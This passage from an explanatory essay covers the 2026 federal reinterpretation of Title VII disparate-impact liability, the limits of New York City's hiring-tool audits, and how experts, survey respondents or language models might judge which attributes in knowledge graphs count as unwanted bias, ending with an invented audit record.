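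The Office of Legal Counsel adopts that suggestion. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. To save Title VII from being unconstitutional, the office reads three limits into it:

- Selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", and only those with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
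- The worker must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The worker must also prove that an alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, including in what it costs.

The office's examples of presumptively job-related procedures include background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements. The aptitude tests and graduation requirements closely resemble those the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That description of the company is fair, but the Court accepted that there was no discriminatory intent and ruled against Duke Power because of the requirements' effects.

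The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the Guidelines partly on practical grounds. It counts 34 pieces of documentation labeled essential for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. It considers these requirements incomprehensible to a typical employer and far stricter than the statute, which in its view requires only that a practice be a reasonable way to serve a valid interest. The Guidelines don't require validation where there is no adverse impact, but the office points out that an employer often won't know whether there is any until it has compared results by race and sex.

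Some of this criticism is convincing. A shop with 12 employees can't run a meaningful correlation study, and a hundred-page technical report is a lot to require for a test that may be perfectly sensible. But the presumption in favour of employers does much more than reduce paperwork. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and the 1991 Act defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. A court that presumes a practice is job-related relieves the employer of most of that burden.

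The presumption would also change how a court viewed the résumé program. An employer could plausibly say that lacrosse teaches teamwork, so the worker would probably lose at the second step. The name Jared has no similar explanation and might count as arbitrary. A court applying the standard would therefore treat sport and given name differently, as Keidar and colleagues' practitioner did, and for the same reason, that only the sport's connection to the job sounds sensible. In the sales territories example, the court would accept a predictor that had nothing to do with selling.

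### The critics' replies

On 1 July, a group of former EEOC officials calling themselves the EEO Leaders published a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out their five arguments. The first is that the Office of Legal Counsel describes Title VII as a ban on acting from certain motives, but the statute's text has since 1964 also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects.

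Second, they argue that the Supreme Court has applied both kinds of liability for decades without finding a conflict with equal protection. No other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and the majority reconciled the two kinds of liability by requiring a strong basis in evidence before an employer discards a test. Third, they say that the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts both Title VII and the Court's decisions, and would encourage employers to use criteria that nobody has checked.

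Fourth, the critics argue that the Office of Legal Counsel gives no evidence that the established reading of the law pressures employers into race-based decisions. *Ricci* shows that this happened at least once, but one city's mistake is little evidence of how often it happens. An employer worried about a disparity can also validate its test or look for a better one without choosing people by race. The critics add that *Callais* was about how electoral districts are drawn and has little bearing on hiring.

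Finally, the former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated hiring systems. Charlotte Burrows, a member of the group who chaired the EEOC, argues in her essay *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such a system can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Requiring proof of intent works badly for these systems, because a program that favours applicants named Jared has no intent, and the employer may not know about the preference.

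Industrial psychologists, who design and validate hiring tests, say the Guidelines help employers. In December 2025, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) described them in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) as a research-supported framework for hiring on merit. It argued that removing them without a replacement would undermine the merit-based hiring the executive order was meant to promote. It also warned that without them employers would face more legal challenges and less certainty in defending themselves. SIOP's members have an interest in the matter, since many do validation work for a living. But lawyers who advise employers have raised a similar worry. In a podcast by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, one noted that rescission could remove the safe harbour employers now get from validating their tests.

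### What the opinion changes in law

The opinion does not amend Title VII or overrule *Griggs*, and courts do not have to follow it. Lawyers disagree about which parts of the government it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Both say it is not a court ruling. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement.

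Federal enforcement had mostly stopped before the opinion appeared. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC ordered its field offices in September 2025 to close every disparate-impact investigation by the end of that month. Workers whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters permitting them to sue on their own, and one sued the EEOC for closing her case. The agency also eliminated the posts of many statisticians and labour economists. A worker who suspects a screening program of bias now has to pay for analysis that those employees could have done.

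Some states have moved the other way. In December 2025, New York and New Jersey extended disparate-impact liability under their own employment laws. Epstein Becker Green also lists Illinois, which passed its own law, and five states that already had such liability, including California and Colorado. A national employer that stopped validating its tests because of the opinion could therefore still lose a disparate-impact case in those states.

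The EEOC is moving to rescind the Guidelines, but they appear to remain in effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. As of early December, there were no reports that the rescission had become final. Readers can confirm its status in the Federal Register, where agencies publish final rules.

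Two other EEOC withdrawals are easy to mistake for this one, but neither repealed the Guidelines. On 30 June, the agency rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. It later revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported.

Even a final rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, according to the EEOC's own summary. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to them from its regulations, citing the June opinion. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, that rule took effect on 31 July, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. For private employers, the statute's second step would remain, and courts would have to decide what counts as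 proof without an official EEOC manual.

The Supreme Court may settle the conflict that Scalia predicted. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes it as ready for the Court to resolve and notes that the Court's membership has changed greatly since *Ricci*. Until it does, employers have one standard from the executive branch and a stricter one in the precedents that courts apply.

### What current hiring audits leave out

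New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to audit automated hiring tools but not to validate them. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

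The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a low one. It also doesn't require the audit to examine what the tool measures or whether the job needs it. Under Title VII, such an audit provides some of the evidence needed to show disparate impact, but no evidence that the tool is job-related.

A tool could therefore do well in an audit and still rely on attributes that have nothing to do with the job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and a program would invite 200 of each. If its preference for the name Jared brings in four more men, the selection rates become 20.4% and 20%, and the impact ratio is 0.98. The name is too rare to affect the ratio much, although it decided the outcome for those four men. A job-related requirement can also produce a low ratio. If 60% of the men who apply for pilot jobs at an airline hold a commercial pilot's licence and 30% of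 the women do, the ratio for the requirement is 0.50, but the airline could not drop it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines 116 audits produced under the law. With that many audits, researchers can compare how auditors apply the same rules and what ratios they report. They can't establish whether the tools select for anything relevant to the job, because the law doesn't require auditors to collect that information.

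The published audits may not be typical. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. An employer with a bad ratio also has more reason than others to conclude that its tool is exempt.

Pooling is another weakness. The law doesn't require separate ratios for each job, and an audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which covers about 4 million applications, found that pooled results hid disparities in particular jobs. An invented example shows how this can happen:

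| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Office administrator | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio shows no disparity, but the program favours men for one job and women for the other. A woman who wanted to supervise a warehouse gains nothing from the program favouring women for office jobs. This is the reverse of the Berkeley case, because the disparities appear only when an auditor examines each job separately.

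The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state gave a written test to employees who wanted to become supervisors, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Court held that this favourable final result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects individuals, and those who failed never got the chance to compete for promotion.

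Separate ratios for each job would also make it easier to ask for proof of relevance. An auditor can't do a job analysis for "all positions at all clients", but could do one for warehouse supervisors and then check whether the attributes behind the program's scores are relevant to that job. Splitting the data by job would mean smaller samples and more false alarms, so an auditor could start with the jobs that attract the most applicants.

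### California, Britain and the European Union

California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. An employer whose practice has an adverse impact must show an overriding legitimate business purpose and prove that the practice actually serves it. Just saying that lacrosse teaches teamwork would not be enough. A court can also consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Testing is not compulsory, but the other side can use a lack of testing as evidence against the employer.

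British law calls much the same problem indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU law similarly requires the means to be appropriate and necessary. In both systems the employer must prove the justification, as in the second step under Title VII. A British court also weighs how much the rule harms the group against how much the employer needs it, so a requirement with some value for the job can still be unlawful if the harm is disproportionate.

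In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass to be promoted. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the candidates had to identify the reason, but the Court held that they only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had individually suffered it. The employer would then have to justify the test. This rule suits automated screening because an applicant who can show that a program disadvantages a group will seldom be able to find out which attribute is responsible.

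## Who supplies the domain knowledge, and how far people agree

In employment law, a court makes the final decision on whether an attribute is job-related, after hearing both sides. Keidar and colleagues leave the same decision to a practitioner, who compares the scores and applies "domain knowledge". This seems inconsistent with their objection to choosing relations by hand, because the preconceptions they wanted to avoid can return when the practitioner decides which high scores in the finished table to excuse.

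They defend this by arguing that the scores help practitioners consider more possible biases, and that a person has to make the final choice because biases depend on context and culture. The scores did help in this way, since few people would have thought to check given names. But the main tables cover only the most common relations, three in one dataset and six in the other, so a rarer source of bias could still go unnoticed.

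Auditors can also keep a preconception after seeing the scores. Keidar and colleagues suggest debiasing only given name, which would leave country of citizenship untouched even though the two had similar scores. Citizenship, language and birthplace are closely related to national origin, which discrimination law protects. There may be good reasons to keep these attributes, but the auditors don't give any.

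Kraft and Usbeck describe a similar problem with measures of bias in knowledge graphs. Researchers mostly accept a measure as valid if it finds patterns that match familiar stereotypes. Automatic detection is meant to find unfamiliar biases, but if a measure found one, researchers might conclude that the measure was faulty.

Fisher and colleagues declined to list the professions that may vary with gender, so anyone who uses their measure has to go through the ranking and decide. The most male profession in their Wikidata ranking is baritone, with 44 men and no women, and they treat it as possibly male by definition. Banker, where one may want a neutral prediction, is only two places lower, and its score of 0.121 is too close to baritone's 0.132 to help tell the two cases apart.

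A fixed list would save practitioners this work, but someone would have to write it. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, point out that debiasing rests on social norms that may differ between countries, and they ask whether the same methods could be used for censorship and manipulation. For example, a government could try to hide the fact that nearly all of the country's judges come from one ethnic group by removing the association from a public graph's embeddings and calling this debiasing. Keidar and colleagues cite the warning and hope that numerical scores will reduce the risk. With scores, others could catch someone who removed a relation with no measurable association, but a censor is more likely to target strong associations, which score high.

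### What an expert can settle

Janowicz and colleagues extracted all the popes, American five-star generals and American presidents from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. They then ran a program that searches a graph for general rules, and it found with high confidence that popes, five-star generals and presidents are male.

The rules that popes, five-star generals and American presidents are men all fit the data, but for different reasons. Popes are male by definition. Every five-star general was a man, and the rank is no longer in use, so that rule will never apply to anyone new. Every American president so far has been a man, but the law allows a woman to hold the office.

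Experts in church law, military history and the constitution could establish all of this, but they could not determine from that knowledge whether a question-answering service should treat past presidents as evidence about future ones. That is a normative question about which differences are acceptable.

The same division applies to sport. A coach can explain what a goalkeeper does, and a historian can document how teams assigned positions. An experienced Wikidata editor can explain how the data came about, which matters because the data has large gaps. According to Radstok and colleagues, more than 97% of the people in Wikidata have no known religion and more than 83% have no known language. A bias score for languages is therefore calculated only from the minority of people whose languages an editor entered.

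An editor would also know that the same label can mean different things. Janowicz and colleagues compared three databases that all have a class called "theater". One is meant to list every theatre that exists today, another lists those of cultural or historical interest, and the third lists those that matter to works of art. An auditor who didn't know this could mistake the effects of these different purposes for real differences between theatres.

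People can disagree even about entries that seem factual. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which Gianluca Demartini asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain, and their answers varied widely. Demartini proposed asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds. An auditor could then see where an entry came from, though this wouldn't end the dispute.

Knowing the facts gives an expert no special authority over the normative question. A football coach knows better than an auditor what a quarterback has to do, but that doesn't entitle the coach to decide whether a league may pay people less because earlier coaches moved them to another position. Lawyers and ethicists can give useful advice because they know the arguments and what the law currently requires, but the public may still want a different law.

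In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) leaves the choice of which attributes need protection from proxies to "domain experts, democratic processes, or public opinion". Domain experts acting alone are the weakest of these options because they may have an interest in the answer and can be wrong about the facts. For example, the coaches who steered Black quarterbacks into other positions probably thought they were applying domain knowledge.

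### Asking ordinary people

Some researchers have asked members of the public to judge which associations are unwanted bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word embeddings using a program that produced analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". Some pairs, like sister and brother, differ in gender by definition, while others, like nurse and surgeon, match a stereotype.

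Ten crowd workers rated each of 150 analogies. At least half the raters called 72 of them appropriate, and at least half called 29 stereotypical. So at least 49 analogies got neither label from half the raters.

Bolukbasi and colleagues list softball–baseball and volleyball–football among their stereotyped pairs. American colleges mostly offer softball to women and baseball to men. A rater could therefore correctly call the softball–baseball pair either a stereotype or an accurate description of college sport.

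Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked a more direct question. They told 576 Americans that judges in Florida were using a program to help decide who could be released on bail. The participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair for the program to use each of ten kinds of information. These are the answers of the 196 participants recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, leaving out neutral ratings:

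| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
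| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

The consensus score is

consensus = 1 − *H* / log 3, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃)

and the three values of *p* are the shares who answered fair, neutral and unfair. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers split evenly. By this measure, people agreed strongly on only two of the ten items. The other 380 participants, whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the American population, agreed even less.

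### Why people disagree

The survey also asked participants to rate eight properties of each kind of information, including whether it was relevant, reliable or private, whether the person had chosen it, and whether it could cause the defendant to breach bail. They also rated whether it could result from belonging to a protected group and whether using it could harm such groups.

A simple statistical model could then use a person's eight ratings to predict whether they would call the information fair. It was right 88% of the time for the crowd workers, while always guessing the majority view of each item would have been right about 72% of the time. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47. No other property multiplied them by more than 1.29. The two properties about protected groups had no significant effect, although the survey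 didn't ask about race or gender as inputs.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the properties of the information they are judging, especially the causal ones. For every item, consensus was below 0.2 on whether the information results from group membership or causes harm to groups. The researchers found this pattern encouraging because better data might settle some of the causal disputes and so bring people's judgements of fairness closer together.

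This is too hopeful if "relevant" already means something close to "fair to consider". A participant who thinks a court should ignore someone's friends may call those friends irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness hardly changed the ratings of the properties, but people may have had fairness in mind anyway. For playing position and given name, relevance is also the point in dispute, so a survey finding that people consider position relevant would only restate the practitioner's view.

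### Later surveys

In a follow-up survey from December 2021, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of eight inputs to the same kind of bail decision, this time including age, gender and race. They report the results in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, first posted in 2020 and later revised. Conservatives rated the inputs as fairer than liberals did, and the most conservative and most liberal respondents differed by about one point on the seven-point scale. But all political groups ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with the current charge and previous offences at the top and age, gender and race at the bottom.

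People who had attended a bail hearing were 0.7 to 0.8 points more critical of using juvenile crimes. Working in law made no detectable difference, but only about 25 participants worked in law, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Neither result shows what caused the opinions, but together they suggest that a panel of lawyers and engineers could lack a view that people with direct experience of the decision would bring.

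The same paper summarises a 2021 study by Michele Albach and James Wright, who asked people about six decisions, including loans, insurance and hospital care. People's judgements were mostly consistent across the six, and only 21 of 4,536 possible links with race, gender or education were significant. This is some evidence that not every judgement depends on context. But the study did not cover hiring. Employers routinely ask about education, yet only 21% of the crowd workers in the 2018 survey thought it was fair to use in bail decisions.

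A more recent study found a disagreement that facts may not resolve. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 participants, one about hiring and one about bail. Each participant read about a program that treated groups equally, favoured historically privileged groups or favoured historically marginalised ones, or about a program whose treatment of groups was not described.

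Across politics, race and gender, people approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated favouring the marginalised as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, participants from racial minorities disagreed about it with those from the majority. Participants also disagreed about which groups, if any, were marginalised.

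Lima and colleagues told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had been unjust to marginalised groups, but this had no effect on opinions of the program that favoured those groups. The text named no particular group and gave little evidence, so better information might do more. But an auditor should not expect a short briefing to produce agreement on whether to correct for past discrimination in who played quarterback.

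### Putting the judgement into a procedure

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, separate the normative judgement from the computation. They call whoever makes the judgement the *oracle*. Their program looks inside a trained classifier for steps in the calculation whose result is strongly associated with a protected attribute and also influences the output. To measure influence, it takes pairs of people at random and inserts the second person's result for that step into the first person's calculation:

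influence = P(the first person's output changes)

The oracle then judges each step the program has found. If the oracle rejects one, the program replaces part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. The program repeats the search until it finds nothing else that the oracle rejects.

In one test, Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income data without the gender column. Its first step used family relationship, which they expected an oracle to reject because it largely restates gender. In another test, on Japanese credit applications, being jobless was more strongly associated with gender than the classifier's final decisions were, but they thought a lender could justify using joblessness as a business necessity. The program would find both steps in the same way, so only the oracle's judgement would distinguish them.

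The method does not specify who the oracle is. Datta and colleagues expect "human experts" to fill this role and assume that their rulings are available. The oracle rules only on what the program detects, and the program will not find a proxy if the data lack the real-world association behind it.

An audit can also miss an attribute because it is rare. Suppose a hiring program favours people named Jared, and one applicant in 1,000 has that name. Two random applicants differ in whether they are called Jared only about 0.2% of the time, so the influence of the step that checks the name cannot exceed 0.002. Almost any threshold would exclude that step, and the oracle would never be asked about it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the normative judgement.

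Low thresholds have the opposite drawback. Tschantz points out that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any attribute a proxy. He suggests starting with the attributes that have the strongest association or that meet further conditions, such as influencing the decision.

Causal graphs involve a similar division of work, in which experts draw the arrows and someone else decides which paths are acceptable. The 2018 survey suggests that agreeing on a single graph would be hard, but it asked the public, and specialists who know the evidence might agree more. An auditor could ask several experts to draw graphs independently and check whether the verdict depends on which graph is used. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mention a method by Chris Russell and colleagues that can use several competing graphs at once.

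For baseball positions, one expert might draw a path from race to position through managers' prejudice, while another might draw it through role models. The auditor would have reason to worry about the first path even if both experts agreed on all the data. If both paths are plausible, the auditor should report that the verdict depends on an unsettled historical question.

### Asking a language model

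A company might prefer a language model to sort attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones. There are few published accuracy figures for this exact task. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, where they examined whether models distinguish between social groups only where they should.

They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question concerns a shop that bans headwear, which may refuse a baseball cap but has to consider accommodating a hijab. The two scores are

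difference awareness = *A* / (all questions where groups differ)

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*)

where *A* is the number of times the model correctly picks a group, and *F* is the number of times it picks a group when it should have treated them alike. If a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks one in 200 of the others, it scores 0.60 and 0.75. Guessing at random gives about 0.33 on both.

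Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b had scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. This is partly because a model that ignores group differences can pass 32 of the 37 older tests the researchers reviewed. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. Asking for more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. An auditor who tells a model to be fair before it sorts attributes could therefore end up with legitimate links listed as suspect.

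The ten models are now old, and current ones probably do better on the factual questions, which cover topics such as employment statistics and American law. Better models would not settle the normative questions. One set asks whether more effort should go into recruiting particular groups into an occupation, and many of the conservatives in Lima and colleagues' study would probably reject the answer key. On such questions, a high score means that a model's answers match the researchers' values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

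A model could still draft a description of what a job involves and cite sources for someone to check. If it also classified the attributes as job-relevant or as unwanted bias, the auditor would need to know whose standard it had applied.

### An audit record for playing position and given name

Kraft and Usbeck recommend that publishers document the intended use and limitations of knowledge graphs and embeddings, with contact details for complaints. An auditor could similarly document each decision to keep or remove an attribute. The record below is for an invented service that suggests missing occupations to Wikidata's editors, who check every suggestion. The scores are from the 2021 audit, but the panel, votes and thresholds are made up.

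| | Playing position | Given name |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest a missing occupation | Suggest a missing occupation |
| Decision | Keep | Remove |
| Kind of link | Part of the job for professional players | Correlation, mostly through sex, age and origin |
| Evidence | DPD of 1.11 to 1.26; editors confirm that the field describes how athletes play | DPD of 0.51 to 0.63, partly noise from rare names; no task in the job involves a name |
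| Still unknown | How often the field is empty for women footballers | How much of the score remains among people of the same sex, age and sport |
| Who decided | Facts: two editors of sports biographies. Acceptability: a panel of seven, 7 to 0 | Facts: a statistician and an editor. Acceptability: the same panel, 5 to 2 |
| Objections | Coaches have assigned positions partly by race; the field is often empty when the occupation is missing | Some people take a name because of their job, as popes do; accuracy may fall |
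| What would reverse it | Anyone uses the output for pay or recruitment, or keeping position widens the gap between men and women by over 5 points | Removing names lowers accuracy for any large group by over 2 points |

The record lists the people who established the facts separately from those who judged what was acceptable. The panel should include people whom the errors affect, such as women footballers whose entries lacked an occupation, and people with different political views. If the panel's vote is split, it should publish the split. In this example, two members wanted to keep given names because they put accuracy first, and a reader who agrees with them can see that the panel considered their view.

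The panel also fixed the conditions for reversal before seeing any test results. To check the one for playing position, an engineer could hide the occupations of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are known to be footballers, then count how many the system recovers:

| | Men recovered | Women recovered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With playing position | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Without playing position | 79% | 74% | 5 points |

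Keeping position widens the gap by 7 points, so under the panel's rule it should be removed. But without position, the system would miss 60 more of the 1,000 women. The rule is based only on the gap, so the panel would have to decide whether narrowing it is worth more errors for everyone, including the women the rule was meant to protect. If the gap turns out to be wider because women players' positions are missing from the data, the panel might prefer to keep position and ask editors to fill them in.

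A different task needs a new record. If a club used playing position to hire a goalkeeper, the evidence would have to include validation, and the objection about coaches would be stronger.
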